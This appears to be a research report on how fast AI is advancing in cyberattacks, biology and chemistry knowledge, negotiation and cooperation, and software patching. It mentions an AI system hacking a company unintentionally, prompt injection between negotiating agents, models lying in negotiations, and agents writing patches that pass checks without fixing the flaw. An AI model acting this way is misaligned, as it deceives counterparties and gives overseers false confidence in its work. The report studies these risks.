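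The evidence that AI hacking causes harm is weaker than the evidence that AI is good at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites AI companies' findings that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. This shows that attackers find AI useful, but not how many attacks would have failed without it. The "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance warned in June that AI could get past existing security practices within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, but this was a forecast. The Hugging Face incident in July did show that AI can hack a real company without anyone intending it to.

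### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, AISI mostly compares models with human experts. It has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, which cover topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the experts in biology. They overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than they did, at roughly 61%. Chemistry scores were also rising quickly, but models led the experts by a smaller margin.

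Models also do well at troubleshooting failed experiments. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44% on the biology questions. This skill is more worrying than textbook knowledge because a beginner without a teacher can easily get stuck when an experiment fails.

But these scores may make AI look more useful than it is. An expert who scores 38% presumably knows one field well and is guessing about several others, whereas a model's training covers all of them. Laboratory work requires deep knowledge of one procedure and the ability to carry it out. AISI also uses other AI models to grade the troubleshooting answers and is still working on how to check those grades.

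The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere, covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Experts score 21.6% on it. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and not a distinct step up.

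The same two models differed much more at hacking than at biology. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, while its biology scores rose on some tests and fell on others. This suggests that an upgrade can improve hacking a great deal without doing much for biology. It doesn't show how much faster hacking is improving, because the hacking result measures time and the biology scores measure accuracy.

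The two models' scores are not good evidence that AI progress in biology has stopped. OpenAI released the models only about two months apart, and faulty questions may be holding their scores down. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have also risen over the past three years.

Answering questions is also different from inventing something new. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. This is reassuring, but the experts deliberately used simple, open-ended prompts, as a non-specialist might. A specialist who steered the model might get more from it.

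Generative AI models other than general-purpose language models are also a concern. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported using one to design a synthetic virus, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Chatbot scores therefore measure only part of what AI can do in biology.

### What happens when beginners use AI

Uplift trials come closer to measuring real danger. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

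*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found a similarly large effect on other computer-based work. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The researchers assigned another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, to do longer coding tasks either with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Overall, participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

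The AI models often did better alone than the participants using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models. The study was small, some participants had experience writing prompts for AI, and, most importantly, nobody had to do any laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous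 biology questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no significant difference to the main result. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Hong's study is the best public evidence against the idea that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a bioweapon maker. Zhang's participants had access to models of about the same age, so better models do not explain why AI helped so much more with tasks done on a computer. Physical skill is part of the explanation, and participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong answers when participants needed exact genetic sequences or materials.

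However, the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that AI raises the chance of success. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

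The true effect in mid-2025 was therefore probably positive but modest. It may be larger now, since the models in the trial are more than a year old. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that beginners lack and might gain more from good advice. AISI reports that beginners in its unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But that may be because the most motivated participants used AI more, and Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success at growing cells.

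There are few known cases of suspected misuse. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five potential attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted attack was imminent, and it is hard to tell a weapons programme from legitimate research. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. That was a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the models could provide such help.

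The evidence on chemical weapons is even weaker. Both trials were about biology, so the case for rapid progress in chemistry rests mainly on AISI's written questions, which leave out the difficulty of obtaining materials and handling them safely. The more than 100 national security experts surveyed in 2026 were more worried about pandemics than about chemical attacks, which makes sense because chemical agents do not spread from person to person.

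### Nuclear and conventional weapons

AISI's trends report covers hacking, biology, chemistry and several other areas, but does not list nuclear or conventional weapons. Bengio and colleagues have no chapter on them either. The lack of coverage makes it hard to give even a rough rate of progress for these weapons. It does not show that AI is bad at weapons work, because a realistic test of nuclear design would involve classified information and a government would have good reason to keep the results secret.

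There is a strong argument that faster progress in AI changes little for nuclear weapons. A chatbot cannot supply the plutonium or enriched uranium that a small group would lack, and a state that can produce them probably has physicists who can do the rest of the work. AI could still help such a state run its enrichment plants or design parts more quickly, but measuring this would require a trial with real engineers, and no government is likely to publish the results.

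Conventional weapons are harder to judge because the term covers so many things. AI could help people design a cheap drone, write the software that steers it or choose its targets. METR's time horizons suggest that AI is improving very quickly at writing the software. Progress in steering a weapon in the real world may be closer to progress in self-driving, where Kwa and Cheng found a doubling time of about 20 months, but a weapon also has to cope with an enemy trying to jam or deceive it. These comparisons are indirect, and an army using thousands of drones could collect far better data than any public benchmark has.

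## How fast is AI getting better at negotiation and cooperation?

AI models have become much better at finding deals that benefit both sides, and in a test from early 2026 the best of them outperformed business students. But nobody seems to have run the same negotiation test on successive generations of models, so there is no doubling time to compare with the ones for hacking. Willingness to cooperate, which is separate from negotiating skill, has risen in Google's models and fallen in OpenAI's small ones.

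### What cooperation requires

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides cooperative ability into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. Preparing for a pandemic requires all four. Governments must understand one another well enough to agree on a fair division of the costs, even though they differ in how much harm they expect and how much they can afford to pay. They must communicate reliably about things a country may want to hide, such as a new outbreak. Their commitments must hold in a crisis, when each government is under pressure to keep medical supplies for itself. They also need technically competent institutions that countries accept as legitimate.

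Most experiments on AI test understanding and communication, which a researcher can observe in a single conversation. Commitment is harder to test. A model can promise anything, so the other side needs a reason to believe the promise, such as a reputation, a contract or, between states, a way to verify compliance.

Being able to cooperate is also different from being inclined to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner, and Llama and Phi cooperated more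 with changing partners than with the same one. These models mostly cooperated more than people did, but unlike people, they seem to have missed that cooperating makes more sense with a partner who will be there to return the favor.

A good negotiator for one side may also be bad at finding deals that are good for everyone. Suppose an inventor licenses a product to a firm before a regulator has approved it. The inventor thinks approval has a 60% chance and the firm thinks 10%. If they haggle over a single payment, say $40,000, one side can gain only what the other loses. But they could agree on $10,000 now and a $100,000 bonus if the regulator approves. The firm would then expect to pay $20,000 on average and the inventor would expect to receive $70,000, so both would consider this better than the $40,000 payment. To find this deal, they have to discover that they disagree about the odds.

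### From Diplomacy to business negotiations

An early success was CICERO, which Meta announced in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The rules do not require players to keep their promises. One part of CICERO predicted what the other players would do and planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages that fitted the plan. CICERO ranked among the stronger players in an online league where people did not know they were playing against an AI. But Meta had built it only for Diplomacy, so it could not negotiate in other settings.

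General-purpose models can now do both. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on scenarios from a business school's negotiation courses. In one scenario, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate salary, start date, location and other terms. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own interests and what it gets if the talks fail. To measure joint gains, the study had each model negotiate with a copy of itself 20 times and calculated the two sides' combined gain as a share of the maximum possible. It compared the results with those of 23 pairs of business students who had just taken a negotiation course.

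| Negotiators | Joint gain achieved | With a planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Business students | 87.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the planning aid, three models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. The aid is software that has the model track what the other side seems to want and set goals for each round. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. Much of the improvement therefore came from this software and did not require a better model.

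Tests in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself may overstate its ability. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 23 models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself, and found that similar models cooperate more. A government's AI negotiator might well face one built by a different company.

Zhu and colleagues also had different models negotiate against each other and rated them on the share of the joint gain they won. The ratings imply that GPT-5, the highest-rated model, would take about 56% of the gain against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the lowest-rated model about 41%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth at winning a share, although it was the worst of the 13 models at creating joint gains. Gemini 3 Pro created far more but ranked seventh at winning a share, though the difference between the two in winning a share is well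 within the margin of error. Measuring only who won would therefore have missed most of the improvement that matters for coordination.

Against the students, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain in a negotiation over a property's price. In a job negotiation with several issues, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The students had just received coaching for that kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning aid.

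Some of the models' success came with dishonesty. AI graders judged that GPT-5.2 lied in about 34% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in about 40%, compared with 11% for Grok 4. Lying was more common in pure price haggling, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. A company that trained its negotiating agent purely to win could therefore end up with a less honest one. In diplomacy, where the same parties deal with each other for decades, such a small gain would not be worth the dishonesty.

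How people instruct an agent can also affect how well it negotiates. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often, which also earned them more points overall in negotiations with several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, friendly agents got less and dominant agents got more.

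This was the largest of the contests, but it does not measure the pace of progress, because every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that prompt injection, in which one agent slips instructions into its messages to manipulate the other, affected the results in ways that negotiation theory does not explain.

### Agents that trade for people

In the contests, the researchers decided what each side wanted, but an agent that works for a real person has to find out and understand what that person wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then traded on their behalf with a budget of $100 and no further human input. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.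 On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was close to 4.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

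The price differences only moved money from one employee to another. People with Opus also completed about two more deals on average, which could be an overall gain, since both sides of a trade usually expect to benefit. But some of those deals might otherwise have gone to people with Haiku. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a better model helps its user than that it makes everyone better off. If one country had a much better AI negotiator than another, the weaker side might accept a bad treaty without realizing it.

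A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded books for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though it is still a modest result. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users, rather than because they traded badly.

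If that is also true of diplomacy, better bargaining skill alone will not help much. A negotiator's instructions leave out many of the trade-offs a government would accept, and ministers may not know what they prefer until they see a specific offer.

In both of Anthropic's experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Project Deal, whereas telling them to be dominant helped them win more per deal in Vaccaro's contest. Project Deal, with 69 people, may have been too small to detect such an effect.

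### AI as a mediator

A mediator tries to help both sides and usually has no stake in the result. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, is the best-known example of an AI system that does part of this work. It helps a group that disagrees about a political question to find a statement its members can support:

1. Each person writes down an opinion.
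2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system selects one that does well across the whole group.
4. The members criticise the draft, and the system uses their comments to revise it.

Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. The system is useful where people have more in common than they realize, but agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on a treaty, because nobody in the group had to give up territory or money afterwards or trust the others to do so.

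*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary mediation by giving people in a dispute an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator, or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs between issues. It may also have helped people find larger joint gains where these were available, but that result was only marginally significant and could be due to chance. Beating novices is also a low bar, and the experiment did not test other parts of an experienced mediator's work, such as deciding whom to invite, when to meet and what to leave unsaid.

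### A public goods game

In 2025, two studies suggested that AI might become less cooperative as it becomes better at reasoning. Both used public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common project that benefits everyone equally.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round every player receives 20 tokens. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally, so if all seven are in the same group, a player who contributes $c_i$ tokens ends up with

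$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}c_j.$$

Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes all 20, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token they contribute. If six players contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the seventh ends up with 47.4 tokens and the others with 27.4. Selfish players would therefore all contribute nothing, even though each would end up with more if everyone contributed everything.

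In each round, players could also choose to join a group whose members each received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. If all six contributors spend one token each to punish the seventh player, that player loses 18 and ends up with 29.4, which is less than the 32 from cooperating. But if only five do, the seventh player ends up with 32.4, slightly more than from cooperating. Each contributor would prefer that the others spend their tokens on punishment, so enforcing cooperation is itself a cooperation problem. The game is therefore a simple test of whether models will support an institution, though the researchers had already written its rules.

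| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than all four ordinary models tested. They also tended to join the group with punishments less often, although o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 when it reasoned for longer, so the table does not show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. That comparison is weak because the high reasoning setting had only one run. o1-preview also had only one run.

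*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a simpler game in which four players each decide once whether to contribute, and the game doubles the contributions. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, but its reasoning version in only 2. Reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without it and 93 with it. In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o, but the group as a whole earned less.

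Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step, and its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. This is better evidence that reasoning was the cause, because the model stayed the same. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". These instructions may have pushed it towards selfishness.

A low contribution also doesn't show that a model is unable to cooperate. In a game played only once, contributing nothing earns the most points, and a model that has practised on maths problems may treat the game as another problem with a correct answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not tell the models what to aim for. A company using an AI negotiator would normally give it a goal, and these experiments cannot show how well the models would cooperate if they had one.

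### Do newer models still contribute less?

The newer evidence suggests that reasoning does not generally make models selfish, though some recent models still hardly cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including three public goods games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that reward strategic thinking or coordination, which suggests that cooperation rates vary mostly because some models are less inclined to cooperate.

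Turning on reasoning barely changed how often the models cooperated in this study. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate differed by no more than a percentage point. This is the most direct evidence against a general rule that reasoning reduces cooperation, although the study combines several games, so it doesn't exactly repeat the 2025 experiments.

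Many newer models adjust to their partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with partners who tried to exploit them. Adjusting in this way is closer to skilled cooperation than cooperating every time, because it gives the other side a reason to cooperate.

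But the models in Affonso's study differed sharply in the last of ten rounds, when a player could defect without being punished. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, whereas people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which suggests that its cooperation depended on the threat of punishment.

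The direction of change depends on the company. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 and 6.3% in GPT-5. (The 33-fold fall that Affonso reports compares GPT-4o Mini with the even smaller GPT-5 Nano.) The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Part of the gap between it and GPT-5 Mini could come from the method, since the small models also played one another, while the largest models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination.

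A more serious problem with these trends is that the same model can behave very differently from one study to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time in Affonso's study but in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's. Uncooperative opponents do not explain the difference, because in Affonso's games the model cooperated only 12.5% of the time after its opponent had just cooperated. The difference probably comes from how the researchers described the games, or from the number of rounds, since Affonso's games had many and Li and Shirado's had one. If such details can make the same model cooperate almost always or almost never, a trend in one set of games may not predict how models behave in real negotiations.

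### Is there a rate of progress?

PieArena comes closest to measuring a rate of improvement, because it includes several generations of models. In the job negotiation, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, missed 19.5% of the possible joint gain, and GPT-5, released in August, missed 4.0%. Between those two releases, the missed gain halved about every 1.8 months. But GPT-5.2, released in December, missed 7.6%, nearly twice as much as GPT-5. Over the full eight months, the missed gain therefore halved about every six months. Each figure comes from 18 or 19 completed deals, so the apparent decline in performance after GPT-5 may be chance.

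The jump between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may also have been a one-time gain. In PieArena's contests between models, GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5 got them right 99.6% of the time. A negotiator that cannot work out what an offer is worth will miss good trades, but once its arithmetic is nearly perfect, better arithmetic can improve its results little further. Arithmetic is not the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually calculated correctly but achieved only 82.2% of the possible gain. GPT-5 achieved 96%, which leaves too little room to measure several more generations of models with the same scenario.

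The results vary too widely to support even a rough doubling time, and they come from only one kind of negotiation. PieArena covers talks between two parties with fixed payoffs, whereas an arms control agreement may involve dozens of governments whose priorities change. Adding agents can cause problems even when they all want the same thing. Anthropic reports that coordination becomes much harder when AI agents depend on one another's work, as they do in large software projects.

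Progress could still be fast in simple bargaining, because a computer can check the result. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a simulator in which models negotiate prices with each other and their scores serve as rewards for further training. Developers could reward joint gains as easily as a better price in a simulation where they know both sides' interests. They cannot score whether a promise will hold in a crisis or whether countries will accept a new institution, so AI will probably improve more slowly at those parts of cooperation.

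## How fast is AI getting better at containing destructive technologies?

AI has sped up finding dangers much more than it has sped up removing them. AI models now find software flaws by the thousand and write plausible repairs, but on one demanding test only about half of the best systems' repairs held up. In biology and arms control, AI mostly helps people sort through data. There seems to be no published doubling time for any of these three areas, so the best evidence is about which steps have become faster.

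### Finding, exploiting and patching

Fixing a software flaw takes more steps than exploiting one. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a repair (a patch), check that it breaks nothing and release it, and then every user has to install it. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

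In early 2025, AI agents were better at patching software flaws than at exploiting them, and worst at finding them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on all three tasks, using 40 real flaws in 25 systems. Companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485 for these flaws. With up to three attempts per task, the best agent succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks that required finding a flaw. When the agents received a description of the flaw, the best one exploited 67.5% of them and the best ones patched 90%.

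How well a model patched flaws depended heavily on the tools it used. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws with the company's own coding software, but only 35% with the researchers' simpler setup. Its exploit score differed much less, at 47.5% with OpenAI's software and 37.5% with the simpler setup. Better programming tools can therefore strengthen defence even if the model stays the same.

AI has become better at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best score on CyberGym, which tests this skill, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The test is easier than searching from scratch because it gives the model a description of the flaw.

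Patching may have improved more slowly. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had three models exploit and patch the same 209 publicly known flaws:

| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but patched only three more. This is the most direct evidence that AI is improving faster at exploiting flaws than at patching them, but it compares only two models, and the older one is specialized for coding.

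Models may also remember the published solutions to known flaws, so Heldt and colleagues ran a second test in five software environments whose solutions were not public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. Attack and repair tasks are scored differently, so these numbers don't show which skill is ahead overall.

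### Patches that only seem to work

Many tests count a patch as a success if it stops one known attack. In Shen, Li and colleagues' *PatchBench* (2026), the top three agents passed more than 97% of these simple checks. Their pass rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried several related attacks, and to about half when they also checked that the program still behaved correctly.

In one patch for the programming language mruby, the agent blocked a known attack without fixing the mistake that made it possible. Before a program runs, mruby translates it into simpler instructions, and a mistake in that step sometimes caused a crash later on. The agent only added a check where the crash happened. Similar attacks still succeeded, and the program could now give wrong results without crashing.

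PatchBench deliberately uses flaws whose cause is far from where the program crashes, so its tasks are probably harder than average. On 67 of the 213 tasks, all 11 agents failed. But performance levelled off well before the researchers' spending limit, whereas in AISI's simulated network attacks, more computing power kept bringing more progress.

The security company 1Password found similar problems in newer code. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six complex flaws, and the models rarely repaired them completely. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine patching, but some serious flaws are also difficult to patch.

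Careful checking helps, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real programs containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. A patch could earn six points and proof of a flaw only two, which encouraged teams to work on patching. The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws and patched 12 of them.

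In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had experts review the patches. Two simpler AI agents, run for comparison, produced patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong 38% to 46% of the time. For two of the most accurate contest systems, the figure was 16% to 21%. The more accurate systems tended to try several attacks on each patch, or to have an AI model review it.

Ordinary engineering problems, which a better model would not necessarily have fixed, also held the systems back. Several stopped working partway through, probably because they ran out of disk space or memory, and much of the winning team's lead came from having a system that kept running.

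### What happened to the flaws AI found

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws, provides a real-world test of the whole chain. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports counts that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck drew from Anthropic's public records of 2 November:

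| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Glasswing's backlog of possible software flaws is growing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in the eight weeks to 2 November, but only 15 fixes.

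The figure of 217 probably understates how many flaws have been repaired. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026) notes that Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair flaws in their own products without listing them in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone. Even so, 629 is only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported.

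Human checking is a large part of the problem. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000. If each took an hour, checking the rest would take one person working full time more than 11 years. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, but this leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

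Figures on actual attacks seem more reassuring. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the 2025 total, and that researchers found most of them with AI's help. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding.

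If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at 1.4%, twice as many flaws are exploited. Google's much narrower count is also rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 212, two-thirds more than the year before.

The share of published software flaws that attackers exploit is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of software flaws, does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now register flaws. That raises the number published without changing what attackers do.

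The ledger and the exploited share, 1.4%, measure different things. The ledger shows that flaws are being found faster than they are checked and repaired. The exploited share shows that attackers use only a small part of what researchers publish, possibly because a few good flaws are enough. It doesn't measure how quickly maintainers patch flaws, and it leaves out most flaws that are still secret. Together, these figures are compatible with a large repair backlog, a low risk from any particular flaw, and more attacks overall.

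Releasing a patch also creates a new danger for people who haven't installed it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, which can reveal the flaw the patch fixed. The faster attackers can do this, the less time users have to install the patch.

### Does more investment favor attack or defence?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. AI could have a similar effect, since it lets both sides do much more of what they already do.

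A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of each other. Defenders patch a fraction $f$ of the flaws they find. The expected number of unpatched flaws that attackers know about is then

$$E = N p(1-fp).$$

For a program with 20 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defenders patch all they find | Defenders patch half |
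|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Whether AI's skill at finding software flaws will eventually make software safer depends on how many of the flaws they find defenders can patch. If they patch all of them, better searching helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws. After that it helps defenders, because they have already patched most of what attackers find. If defenders patch only half of what they find, better searching always leaves attackers with more usable flaws.

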